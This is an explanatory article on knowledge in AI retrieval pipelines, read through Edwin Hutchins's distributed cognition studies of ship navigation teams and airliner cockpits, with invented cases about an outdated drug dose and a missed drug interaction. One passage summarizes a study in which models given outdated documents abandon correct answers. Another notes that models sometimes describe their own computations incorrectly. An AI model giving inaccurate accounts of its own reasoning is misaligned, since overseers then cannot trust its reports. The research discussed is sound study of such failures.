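# Distributed cognition and knowledge in AI pipelines

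## AI pipelines and the question of what they know

An AI pipeline is a system in which several components, at least one of them a language model, pass results to one another to produce one answer. A component is any part with its own inputs and outputs, such as a search index, a database tool or a language model working from a particular prompt. Many systems that answer questions about a collection of documents are pipelines that search the collection first, then use a language model to write an answer from the results. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a model use documents that were not in its training data, including newer ones.

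When a pipeline divides work among components, it also divides the information. One component may hold a fact that never reaches the component writing the answer, leaving it unclear what the pipeline as a whole knew and which part needs repair. This puzzle predates language models, and the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins treated a ship's navigation team as a single thinking system. Philosophers still dispute whether a group can know something that none of its members knows.

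### How the components work

Clinical guidelines are a common subject for such pipelines because they are long and doctors have little time to search them. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built one using 300 guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in the United Kingdom. They cut the guidelines into 10,195 passages, aiming for 200 to 600 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).

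The first component to act on a question is the **retriever**. Beforehand, an embedding model has turned every passage into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers in the model that Lewis and colleagues settled on, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The question goes through the same model. The retriever then multiplies the question's vector q and each passage's vector d entry by entry and adds up the products:

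s(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

All the vectors have length one, so the sum depends only on how closely their directions agree. The retriever returns the passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues combined this score with an older keyword score that rewards shared rare words, which helps with medical terms. The passage vectors exist before anyone asks a question, which makes the method fast but means that each vector has to summarize its passage without regard to the question.

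A **reranker** makes up for this. It takes the question and one passage as a single input and returns a relevance score, so it can compare a detail in the question with a condition in the passage. Each pair needs its own run of the model, which rules out scoring a whole collection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 100 candidates as the typical shortlist, and its sample code keeps five of them. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches claims on social media to scientific publications. Its developers tried shortlists of 20 to 100, found little difference, and chose to rerank 50 and return five.

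Reranking generally works. In the NICE system, it raised the share of test questions with the right passage in first place from 69.9% to 81.0%, and the share with the right passage in the top five from 96.0% to 98.2%. Keeping only the top five would still have removed the right passage for about 140 of the 7,901 questions. The test was also fairly easy, because a language model had written each question from the passage that counted as the right answer. We can therefore infer little about how well reranking works in a collection where two passages answer the same question and one is out of date.

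The **generator** is the language model that writes the answer. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens, the prompt, to a probability distribution over output sequences, from which the system draws a response. In a RAG pipeline, the prompt contains the question and the passages kept by the earlier steps. A discarded passage can affect the answer only if the model learned the same information in training, and developers often try to stop the model from using what it learned there. Lewis and colleagues instructed their generators to use only the ten passages supplied, and to reply that no relevant guideline existed if the passages did not address the question.

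Some pipelines add a **verifier**, which checks the draft and can reject it. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a pipeline that turns medical reference articles into test cases. A language model compares each draft case with the source guidance and, if the two disagree, has the case regenerated, up to five times. A verifier can catch only the errors its inputs reveal, and this one's inputs included the source. Lewis and colleagues used a narrower check, "faithfulness", only to evaluate their system from outside. It measures whether the claims in an answer follow from the retrieved passages, so an answer that accurately repeats an obsolete passage scores perfectly.

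A **router** picks the component that will handle a request. An **orchestrator** divides a task, assigns the parts to other components and combines their results. Liu and colleagues draw such systems as directed graphs, with models and tools as the nodes and an arrow wherever one node's output feeds another. A node can run, using the outputs of the nodes with arrows into it, once all of those nodes have finished. The graphs contain no loops, so a verifier that sends drafts back can be represented only if each retry is a separate node.

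### Traces, errors and failures

A trace is the stored record of what each component received and produced during one run. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it includes search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, intermediate claims, messages between components and the final response. A trace is usually divided into spans, each covering one step. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, each with an identifier, type, status, start time and duration, and, subject to filtering, its input and output. The software behind *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for locating failures in multi-agent systems, intercepts every language model request and response, and the arguments and results of every tool call.

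Traces in everyday use can record much less. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from the open software-monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, has systems record the type of operation, the model's name and the number of tokens. By default, they leave out prompts, outputs and instructions because these are large and often sensitive. Recording retrieved documents is also optional, and the minimum entry for each is an identifier and a score. The list of standard operations includes retrieval but not reranking. Someone using such a record to investigate a wrong answer could tell that a search took place and that a model wrote 180 tokens, but might have no way to recover which passages the model was given.

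An **error** is a wrong or missing output from one component, and a **failure** is a wrong final answer. The distinction comes from the engineering of dependable computers, where the words have slightly different meanings. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the presumed cause of the error. It also treats each component as a system in its own right, so in its vocabulary a reranker that returns the wrong passages has itself failed, and its failure leaves an error in the larger system.

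Both vocabularies allow for errors that do no harm. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. If a reranker drops a passage containing a fact the answer needs, but one of the five passages it keeps happens to contain the same fact, the final answer is still right. A run of good answers is therefore weak evidence that every component works.

### Two invented cases

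In the **dose example**, a doctor asks a pipeline for the recommended dose of a drug. The document store holds an old guideline that gives the dose as 10 mg and a 2026 correction that lowers it to 5 mg.

| Component | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | The question | 50 passages, with the correction at rank 12 |
| Reranker | The question and the 50 passages | Five passages, including the old guideline but not the correction |
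| Generator | The question and the five passages | The answer "10 mg" |
| Verifier | The answer and the same five passages | Approval |

The case is invented, but most of it is plausible. Bergamaschi and colleagues found enough changes between the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of medical reference articles to build 630 test scenarios across 140 topics. *ARCagent* (2026), which deals with conflicting guidelines on chronic fatigue syndrome, points out that standard RAG returns the most relevant passage without detecting that the sources disagree. A guideline and its correction share nearly all their vocabulary, so a relevance score will not necessarily rank the newer one higher.

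A generator that can answer a question correctly on its own often gets it wrong when given an outdated document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this on 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had changed. For each model, they took the questions it answered correctly unaided and added an outdated document to the prompt. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of the answers from Llama and 37% of those from Qwen, two families of open models, became wrong. With an explicit instruction to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Greater accuracy gave little protection. Of 83 medical questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly on its own, it got 74 wrong when given an outdated document.

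Dates helped only slightly, but when the prompt explicitly stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases tested. So the generator in the dose example might write "10 mg" even if its training data had included the correction, particularly under a prompt like the NICE system's, which forbids it to use anything but the supplied passages. It would probably have done better if the old guideline had included a note of when it expired.

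In the **interaction example**, all the documents are up to date. A doctor asks whether a patient can start a new drug. A tool with access to the patient's record shows that the patient takes brand A, a product index shows that brand A contains compound X, and a safety table shows that compound X must not be combined with the new drug. Together these facts imply that the patient must not take the new drug with brand A, but no single component contains that warning.

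All three facts are necessary. Without the record, there is no reason to think this patient takes anything containing X. Without the index, nothing connects brand A with the entry in the table, and without the table, X looks harmless. An orchestrator that consults the record and the table but skips the index will find a patient on brand A and a prohibition on compound X, and may well report no conflict. A similar problem arises on a larger scale in real medical practice, when doctors apply several guidelines, each written for a single disease, to a patient who has several diseases. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) concerns the resulting harmful interactions.

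### Storing, representing, believing and knowing

Saying that the pipeline "had" the right dose in the dose example could mean several things, only some of which are true.

*Storing* information is the least demanding. The document store contains the correction as a filing cabinet contains a letter, whether or not anyone ever asks about the drug. Engineers count the old guideline as information too, although its recommendation is no longer right. *Representing* something is more demanding, because the information must take a form that stands for some state of affairs and that a component can use. A sentence in the generator's prompt that gives the dose as 5 mg clearly qualifies, since it can shape what the generator writes. The retriever's vector for the same passage is a harder case. It captures the passage's topic well enough for a search, but the retriever only does arithmetic on it and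 never extracts a dose. The reranker processes the full text of the correction but outputs only a score, which is too low for the correction to be selected.

*Believing* something means taking it to be true in a way that guides what one says and does. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but neither example depends on the answer, because we can describe what text each component received and produced without settling it. *Knowing*, on the usual philosophical account, also requires that the belief be true and have the right kind of support. If a generator wrote "5 mg" by luck, from five passages that all gave 10, its answer would be true but would not be knowledge. Wang and colleagues, writing about traces, similarly point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in a system's memory can cause an action without supporting it.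 A trace can therefore show where an answer came from without showing whether the answer had good grounds.

### Did the pipeline know, and where did it go wrong?

In the dose example, the pipeline arguably knew about the correction. The correction was in its store, its retriever found it, and a person with the same 50 passages on their desk could hardly claim not to know about it. But the correction never reached the component that wrote the answer, and no later step could have recovered it. The interaction example is harder because the warning was never written down anywhere, so if the pipeline knew of the danger, it knew something that none of its components represented.

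The second question looks more practical but is hardly easier. The reranker seems the obvious component to blame because it dropped the correction, but its task was to keep the five passages most relevant to the question, and it may have done exactly that. Avižienis and colleagues allow that a service can fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. One could equally blame whoever left the old guideline unmarked in the store, or the design, which gave the verifier the same five passages as the generator, so it could not detect that anything was missing. In the interaction example, the record tool, the index and the table can each return exactly what they hold, with every entry correct, and the patient may still receive a drug that reacts with one they already take.

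## Distributed cognition in navigation teams and cockpits

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins was a civilian scientist at a US Navy laboratory, free to choose his own subject, and he went to sea to study how individual navigators think in their normal surroundings. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recalls that he realized only after his first period aboard how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over several people.

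The approach that grew out of this work, **distributed cognition**, studies the whole group together with its instruments. Cognitive scientists usually explain what a person does by asking how the person represents information and how one representation leads to another. Hutchins asks the same questions about a team with its charts, logbooks and conversation. A team's representations are easier to observe than a person's, because anyone on the bridge of a ship can read the log and listen to the intercom, while a psychologist can only infer what is in someone's head.

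What the investigator follows is the **representational state**, the form a piece of information has at one moment in one medium. Hutchins describes computation as the *propagation* of representational state: a state in one medium brings about a corresponding state in another, often in a very different form. Hutchins's encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed* (2001) includes a small example, a navigator's rule for finding the speed of a ship. The navigator sets the points of a pair of dividers on two charted positions three minutes apart, carries the dividers to a scale of yards and reads, say, 1,500. Dropping the last two zeros gives 15 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so a ship that covers d yards in three minutes is making

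20d / 2,000 = d / 100 knots.

The navigator sets the two metal points of a pair of dividers to the distance between two pencil marks, then places them against a printed scale and reads off the speed. The information changes form at each step, and the navigator never has to multiply or divide.

In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) state two principles that set the approach apart. First, they draw the boundary of a cognitive process around whatever elements work together in it, so a process can be cognitive even if it happens among several people, and is not cognitive merely because it happens in a brain. Second, moving an object or speaking a number can be part of the process, as can anything that happens inside a head. Thinking can therefore be spread across the members of a group, between people and their materials, and over time, when the product of earlier work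 changes what people have to do later.

The first principle leaves much to judgment about where to draw the boundary, because almost anything on a ship affects almost everything else. Hutchins borrows a rule of thumb from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson that the boundary should leave nothing inexplicable, which usually means drawing it where little information crosses.

### The three-minute fix

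One person can navigate a Navy ship in open water, but close to land the work can exceed what any individual can do, so a team takes over. Charles Bazerman describes the team's routine in *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book. The ship is a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls by the pseudonym *Palau*. As it enters San Diego harbor, up to ten people work out its position, usually every three minutes.

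At a signal over the intercom, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks the team has already chosen. Each looks through a telescopic sight linked to the ship's gyrocompass and reads a bearing, the direction of the landmark in degrees clockwise from north. They report the numbers to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each number on a kind of protractor called a hoey and draws a line on the chart through the corresponding landmark. Meanwhile, another team member measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise. The team then repeats the cycle.

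The geometry is simple. If a lighthouse bears 090, due east, the ship must be somewhere on the line running due west from the lighthouse. In general, if a landmark lies at (X, Y) on the chart, measured east and north, and its bearing is θ, the ship's position (x, y) has to satisfy

(X − x) cos θ = (Y − y) sin θ.

A single bearing gives one equation with two unknowns, so it places the ship only on a line. Two bearings give a point, unless the landmarks lie in the same or opposite directions. The team takes a third bearing to help catch mistakes. In practice the three lines never cross at exactly the same point, so they form a small triangle on the chart, which is larger if one of the bearings is wrong.

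The members of the team work with very different representations. According to *Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins, 1989), a bearing may be just three digits on a scale to the bearing taker. The bearing taker knows what the number is for but can do the job without thinking of it as a direction. The recorder has a written list of these numbers. The plotter turns them back into directions and draws them as lines on the chart, and the ship's position first appears where the lines cross. Until then, the bearings in the log and the landmarks on the chart jointly determine the position, but nobody has worked it out. An experienced navigator may have a fair idea of where the ship is from looking out of the window, but that estimate doesn't come from the recorded bearings.

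Anyone standing over the chart can see the result once the lines are drawn, but no one can observe the whole process at once. Bazerman notes that senior members, who have done most of the jobs on the team, may understand all of them without being aware of everything happening at any moment. Even the navigator works mainly from the chart and the log.

Hutchins analyzes the routine using three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr. The top level describes what a system computes, the middle level describes its representations and procedures, and the bottom level describes how these are physically implemented. At the top level, he argues, one description fits every known technical form of navigation. The traditional navigators of Micronesia solve the same problem without charts or numbered bearings. They track how islands near their route shift relative to the points where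 stars rise and set, and they imagine an island if no suitable one is in sight.

The levels also help relate a person's job to the team's. A course guide to the book, UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 3*, asks students to explain why the bottom level for the team is the top level for one of its members. Sighting a lighthouse is the bearing taker's entire problem, but for the team it is part of the machinery that finds the ship's position. Explaining how the bearing taker solves this problem would require another analysis, and Hutchins makes no special commitment about what that would reveal. His account requires only that whatever goes on inside the person is part of the larger computation.

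Dividing the work also changes what has to happen between steps. A navigator working alone can read a bearing and then plot it. On a team, one person has to speak and another has to listen, at a moment when the intercom is free. This makes it plausible that, as Hutchins claims, a group's organization gives it cognitive properties that we could not predict from its members' abilities. He also simulated communities of neural networks and found that more communication did not always improve the result. The same ten sailors could produce a fix faster or slower, or miss it altogether, depending on who talks to whom. This claim is fairly modest, since one can accept it without supposing that the team has a mind.

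The evidence does not support the stronger reading by the sociologist Bruno Latour, who argues in the same symposium that the book shows cognition has nothing to do with individual minds. Hollan and colleagues report that accomplished navigators often feel a bearing as a direction relative to their own bodies, so that to someone facing northeast, 135 degrees feels off to the right. They add that observation alone cannot determine what part such feelings play in the work, and propose experiments to find out. We can learn a great deal about the team's method by recording what passes between people, but we cannot conclude from those recordings that little is happening in their minds.

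Latour makes a better point about boundaries. Hutchins sometimes writes as though the team matched its chart to a world that existed independently of it, but engineers and cartographers placed the landmarks at the harbor entrance with the chart in mind, so the landmarks are part of the system of navigation too. A larger unit of analysis would include the organization of those engineers and cartographers, and Bateson's rule does not obviously exclude it. The team on the bridge is a convenient unit for explaining a single fix, but not the only possible one.

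### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

After his work on ships, Hutchins moved to airliners. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* examines a task that crews perform on every approach to landing. The paper gives a simplified account of the procedure for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, based on an airline's operations manual. It does not document a particular flight, though Hutchins had observed over 100 flights from the cockpit and held a commercial pilot certificate.

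The task arises because a wing shaped for fast flight does not give enough lift at low speed. If the airplane flies too slowly, the wing stalls and the airplane loses height, which is dangerous near the ground. Pilots lower the stalling speed by extending slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back. Each setting has a minimum maneuvering speed that leaves a reasonable margin above the stall. The crew cannot extend everything early because the air puts a load on the slats and flaps at high speed. They have to make each change close to the right speed, which depends on the airplane's weight on that flight.

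About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the crew still has time to spare, the pilot who is not flying prepares the speeds. In Hutchins's illustration, the weight display shows 121,600 lb. The cockpit has a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 lb, and this pilot opens it at the card for 122,000 lb and puts it where both pilots can see it. Each card lists a weight with its matching speeds, so finding the right weight also finds the right speeds. The same pilot reads the speeds aloud, the pilot flying reads them back, and each slides four markers, called speed bugs, into position around the rim of their own airspeed dial.

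| Marker (knots) | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 227 | Minimum maneuvering speed with slats and flaps retracted |
| 177 | Minimum maneuvering speed with slats extended and no flaps |
| 152 | Minimum maneuvering speed with slats extended and flaps at 15° |
| 128 | Landing speed with slats extended and flaps at 40° |

Ten to fifteen minutes later, the airplane begins to slow and the needle moves back around the dial. As the needle nears the 227 marker, the pilot flying calls for the slats. The other pilot moves a handle to the label that matches the spoken words, and the wing changes shape. The pilots change the wing further as the needle approaches the next markers. By now they treat each stretch of the dial as standing for a wing setting. They have to remember which setting goes with which stretch, but they no longer have to remember or even read the speeds.

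The information changed form many times. The crew used a weight in digits to select a card, read the printed speeds aloud, and set markers at those speeds on a dial. When the needle neared one of the markers, one pilot named a setting and the other moved a handle to it. Some of these forms last much longer than others. The booklet can be used for the life of the airplane and the markers for one approach, while a spoken number is lost unless someone hears it.

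On the final approach, the pilots use another marker, an orange one inside the dial, which shows the target speed. The pilot not flying has to announce any deviation of more than five knots. Because the base of the marker is about ten knots wide, that pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of it instead of subtracting one speed from the other. The pilot flying, who is busy watching the approach, hears the announcement and doesn't have to look at the dial. The engineer who had specified the equivalent instrument for the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification did not include the width of the base. The drawings showed a base narrow enough never to hide more than one large tick on the scale, and pilots had found a use for it that the designers never anticipated.

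### Why the markers are not a memory aid

Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call speed bugs memory aids, as people who write about cockpits commonly do, because the bugs give a pilot's memory less to do without improving it. Without them, a pilot would have to remember several speeds and the setting that belongs to each, read the needle's value from the scale, and compare two numbers. The markers let the pilot just look to see whether the needle is near one. The flaps come out at the same speeds either way.

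Hutchins describes this change with a term from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. A **functional system** is a set of structures, some inside people and some outside, that together perform an unchanging task. When the pilots set the markers, they assemble a different functional system for the same task, one in which they judge distance on a dial instead of recalling and comparing numbers. Hutchins calls the whole process a memory because it creates a representational state inside the system, saves it, and uses it to organize what happens later. On this view, the markers are part of the process by which the cockpit remembers the speeds, rather than an aid to the pilots' own memory.

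Hutchins makes the same argument about tools in general. In *Cognition, Distributed* he discusses the nomogram, a sheet with three logarithmic scales, for distance, speed and time. To find the speed of a ship that covers 4,000 yards in seven minutes, a navigator lays a straight edge across those two values and reads about 17 knots where it crosses the third scale. Dividing one number by another is equivalent to subtracting their logarithms, and the spacing of the scales performs the subtraction. The navigator finds the speed without doing any arithmetic, so the nomogram has not improved the navigator's arithmetic. Hutchins therefore distinguishes the skills a person needs to use a tool from the computation carried out by using it.

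The argument about the markers is partly about what "memory aid" means. In the everyday sense, a shopping list is a memory aid because it lets the shopper forget the items, and speed bugs clearly help pilots in the same way. But Hutchins is right to look beyond the pilots' own memories for an explanation. Suppose a psychologist tested the pilots halfway through the descent and found that neither could recall the four speeds. The flaps could still come out at the right time, and the psychologist would learn more by looking at the dials. The two kinds of memory also fail in different ways, since an interruption can make a pilot forget a speed but will not move a marker, even one that the pilot has put in the wrong place.

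According to Hollan and colleagues, when manufacturers replaced the round dial with a digital strip of numbers, they removed the features that pilots used to judge speed by position, apparently without noticing that those features mattered. The Boeing 737-700, then the newest airliner, again had a copy of the old dial, shown on a screen. This fits Hutchins's analysis well, although the paper reports no comparison of pilots' performance with the two displays.

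Hutchins suspects that pilots themselves remember some of the speeds, because they have read them, heard or spoken them, and set them by hand. He says nobody can tell how well or for how long without further evidence. He did not measure what the pilots could recall, so his claim that the cockpit's memory does not consist mainly of the pilots' memories rests on how the task works when crews follow the procedure.

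### Remembering and knowing

The cockpit study gives good reason to think that the crew and their instruments perform a function together. They determine a set of speeds early in the descent and later use it to time changes to the wing's shape, and a complete theory of human memory would not explain how they do this. Remembering the speeds in this way does not establish that the cockpit *knows* them, because Hutchins's definition of memory requires only that a system create a state, save it and use it later, which an alarm clock also does.

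Knowledge also has to be true. If the pilot had opened the booklet to the 112,000 lb page by mistake, both crew members would have set their markers too low. The card, the spoken numbers and the two dials would all have agreed, and the cockpit would have kept the wrong speeds until landing as reliably as the right ones. By Hutchins's definition this would still be a memory, but nobody would say that the cockpit knew how fast to fly.

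In a passage that Latour's review quotes, Hutchins says he wants a notion of cognition as computation that applies equally to events inside one person and to people working with tools and each other. This broad use of "cognition" is a choice of vocabulary, so one can accept all his observations and still refuse to say that the people and tools together know anything, as the philosopher Ronald Giere does.

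The cockpit is also not a clean case of information that no member represents, because either pilot can look at the card or a dial at any time and see that the landing speed is 128 knots. The checklist for the final approach requires both pilots to check their markers. On the ship, the plotter can see the position as soon as the lines cross. In the interaction example, by contrast, the warning about brand A and the new drug never appears anywhere.

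The ship comes closest to that situation for a few seconds in each cycle, after the recorder has written down the bearings and before the plotter has drawn any lines. The log and the chart then contain everything needed to determine the ship's position, but nobody has combined the information. If the plotter stopped at that moment, it would be hard to say whether the team knew where the ship was. Hutchins's account does not settle this, because it explains how a team gets a fix, and this team would not yet have one.

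## An AI pipeline described as a distributed cognitive system

We can apply Hutchins's method to an AI pipeline without deciding whether the pipeline thinks. In the cockpit paper, Hutchins begins with the procedure, roughly as a pilot would explain it. He then describes the speed information outside the pilots' heads, on cards, on dials and in speech, before considering what the pilots might remember. The order matters because describing the external information first limits what anyone can plausibly claim about the pilots' memories.

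A block diagram of a pipeline represents the procedure by showing which component feeds which, but it leaves out the forms that the information takes on the way. *Distributed Cognition: An Alternative Framework for Analysing and Explaining Collaborative Working* (Rogers and Ellis, 1994) recommends describing seemingly trivial actions in increasing detail, because small changes in how people interact are often crucial. In a pipeline, the seemingly trivial actions are the handovers between components.

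### The dose example, handover by handover

In the dose example, the reranker drops a correction that lowers a dose from 10 mg to 5 mg, and the generator answers "10 mg". To describe the pipeline fully, we also assume that its components keep nothing between runs, that the document store holds each document's date in a separate field from its text, and that logging software saves a complete trace, which no component reads.

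| Handover | Information and medium afterwards | How long it lasts | Components that can read it | What the change of form discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query to vector | The question's topic, as a list of numbers | One search | Retriever | Exact wording and much of the detail |
| Vector to candidate list | 50 passages in order of similarity, as text | One run | Reranker | Every other passage in the store, and the reason for each match |
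| Candidate list to ranked five | Five passages in order of relevance, as text | One run | Generator and verifier | 45 passages, including the correction |
| Passages to prompt | Instructions, question and passages, as one sequence of tokens | One call to the model | Generator | Relevance scores and the documents' dates |
| Prompt to draft | A recommended dose, as a sentence | One run, or longer if the doctor keeps it | Verifier | The source of the dose, and the probability of other answers |
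| Draft to verdict | Approval, as a single word | One run | The program that releases answers | Which passages the verifier used, and what it compared |

Some of these losses are harmless. The retriever needs only a rough idea of the topic, and the reranker and generator still get the original question as text. The similarity score is a more drastic reduction, because it turns two long lists of numbers into one number, and quite different passages can get the same score. With vectors of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores the same against a passage at (1, 0) as against one at (0.28, 0.96):

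0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8

0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.8

The candidate list contains both doses, 10 mg and 5 mg, as readable text until reranking drops one of them, which determines the answer. The reranker scores each passage in a separate run, so even at this stage no component has both doses in the same input.

Information can be lost when the passages are put into the prompt. Software inserts them into a template along with the question and some instructions, and if the template has no place for dates, the generator gets an old guideline with nothing to show its age. The draft loses information too, since the doctor sees "10 mg" whether the generator gave that answer a probability of 99% or 55%. The verdict contains the least information. "Approved" here means that the draft agrees with five passages, but the verifier would have returned the same word after checking the draft against the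 entire store.

### What was stored, what was accessible, and what could be compared

Hutchins describes the airplane's weight as a filter on the booklet of speed cards, because it makes one card much more accessible than the rest. The retriever and reranker are filters too. However, a pilot who doubts the card can turn the page, while the generator in the dose example cannot access the other 45 passages. Letting the generator search again would make the pipeline more like the cockpit in this respect.

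The correction was therefore in the store throughout the run and in the reranker's input for part of it, but it was never in the generator's input. A block diagram would look the same whether or not the correction reached the prompt.

Rogers and Ellis describe a similar gap in a hospital where radiographers took X-rays of patients who could not leave their wards. Each patient had a request form with the details, but the radiographers usually saw it only when they reached the patient. By then they had decided who should go, how urgently, and with what equipment, based on a short telephone message that gave little more than the patient's sex, the ward, the type of examination and the time.

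The table's duration column also needs care. Hutchins points out that the speed cards are durable physically and functionally, because the speeds printed on them stay correct for as long as the airplane flies. The old guideline in the dose example is just as durable physically, but its recommendation stopped being correct in 2026, and nothing in the store changed when that happened.

Following the representations also shows where the same information appears twice, so that someone could compare the copies. During the final approach, each pilot checks the markers on their own dial against the other pilot's dial and against the card. The card also shows the weight it applies to, and the fuel panel a few inches above it shows the airplane's actual weight. Comparing the two dials can reveal a marker set wrongly, but the pilots can detect a wrong card only by comparing it with the fuel panel.

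In the dose example, the verifier has the same five passages as the generator and is in the position of a pilot comparing the two dials. Comparing the old guideline with the correction would be more useful, since they give different doses for the same drug. The candidate list is the last place where both are present, so a developer could add a step there to look for disagreements. Comparing every pair of its 50 passages would take 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 comparisons, but a single language model could also read all 50 together. At 200 to 600 tokens per passage, the target length in the NICE guideline system, they would total 10,000 to 30,000 tokens.

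Many current models can accept that much text, but it takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call this window the scarcest shared resource in an agent system. Retrieved documents, instructions and tool descriptions all compete for it. Keeping only five passages is a reasonable way to save space, even though in this case it removes the one that matters.

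### Where the comparison with a crew holds

A pipeline most closely resembles a navigation team in its division of labor and its use of external records. In both, information also changes medium at nearly every step. A bearing passes from a telescopic sight to a voice, a log and a chart, and the doctor's question becomes a vector, a list of passages and a prompt. An investigator can learn much about how either system reached its answer by examining what passed between its parts.

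The resemblance is weaker in what the members know about each other's work. Navigators begin with the simplest jobs, which gather data, and move on to jobs that process it. Seifert and Hutchins observe that a sailor's career follows the same path as a bearing, so anyone in a position to notice an error has usually held the job where it was made. They suspect that nobody planned this. In a pipeline, a reranker has never written an answer and a generator has never searched the store. A generator and verifier may be the same language model with different prompts, and so have the same abilities, but sharing a model doesn't give either one access to the other's input.

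Members of a ship's team also overhear one another. Seifert and Hutchins use the term **horizon of observation** for the part of the others' work that a member can see or hear, and they report that people caught many errors by monitoring those around them. In the dose example, the generator's horizon is limited to its prompt. Connecting every component to every other would widen that horizon but would fill the context window with material that is usually irrelevant.

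Experienced crews can notice when an expected message doesn't come. Rogers and Ellis describe a few seconds of cockpit video that Hutchins and Klausen analyzed. After a call from air traffic control, the first officer expected the captain to say something. The captain stayed silent, so the first officer glanced at him, waited for him to glance back, and then asked for the information. The silence was informative because both men knew the routine. The generator's prompt, by contrast, creates no expectation that a correction should exist, so nothing marks its absence as significant.

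Components that can message each other are more like a crew, but they still need some idea of what to request. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes tasks that stall because one agent has a tool that another needs and neither recognizes that they should coordinate. An agent here is a language model that chooses actions, such as using a tool, over a series of steps. A task can stall this way even if each agent acts sensibly on the information it has.

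Navigators also learn on the job, unlike the pipeline in the dose example. When one navigator corrects a mistake, the person who made it and anyone listening may learn from it. The pipeline would give the next doctor the same wrong answer. This limitation comes from its design. According to Zhou and colleagues, some systems can record what went wrong when a tool call fails, and repeated failures can mark a set of instructions for revision. But those systems need a sign that something failed, and the run in the dose example ended in approval. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a false entry in a system's memory can lead to faulty instructions, which then produce more false records.

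A pipeline is easier to observe from outside than a crew, but at least as hard to observe from within. Hutchins could see the cards and dials but had to guess what the pilots remembered. A complete trace of a pipeline records every handover exactly, so an observer does not have to choose where to look. The software could also save every number the generator computes internally, but the numbers alone do not reveal what they represent.

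According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), experiments have shown in some cases that language models form and use internal representations, for instance of the state of a board game. All of this evidence comes from models studied on their own, not as parts of larger systems. Models also sometimes describe their own computations incorrectly, so asking the generator why it wrote "10 mg" would not settle the matter.

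Hutchins's order of work helps here. The trace shows that the correction was not in the prompt, so the generator cannot have read it there and ignored it. The trace does not show whether the model had learned the new dose in training and followed the old guideline anyway. An investigator would have to test that separately, perhaps by asking the same model the same question without any documents.

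### Applications to language models since 2025

Most recent work that applies distributed cognition to language models is about people using them. In *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) review 28 papers on collaborative writing and argue that people still plan and review but now delegate the writing. They connect this with a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which students who had written essays with ChatGPT struggled to quote from them, and many could not recall their topic a few weeks later. Yukita and colleagues blame excessive delegation and propose tools that generate small pieces of text for the writer to inspect, though they had not yet tested these designs.

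Other work also includes more than the model in the system. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) takes the person and the model together as the unit of analysis, on the grounds that their exchange can drift or settle on an answer too early. Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, uses the interaction as the unit for studying creative work with AI. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies the idea to delusions that develop between a user and a chatbot, and treats cognition as more or less distributed depending on how closely the two are integrated. All three concern conversations that include a person, so they cannot explain how a passage disappears between a retriever and a generator.

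Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026), in *Channels and Substrates*, come closer to Hutchins's method. They follow representational states through speech, gestures, paper and screens as people analyze data on several devices, and they define an interface as the boundary between any two media. By this definition, each handover in the dose example crosses an interface, although their analysis keeps people at the center. *Contextual Memory Intelligence* (2025) objects that distributed cognition describes how systems work without prescribing how to build them. It proposes a memory shared by people and AI that keeps versions of the reasons behind stored information and detects when the information's context has changed. A pipeline with such a memory might have marked the old guideline as out of date.

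Hutchins's own interest in generative AI has a different purpose. Paris IAS's *Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence* (2024) announces a project in which he planned to use the architecture of generative AI as a model of the processes inside a person.

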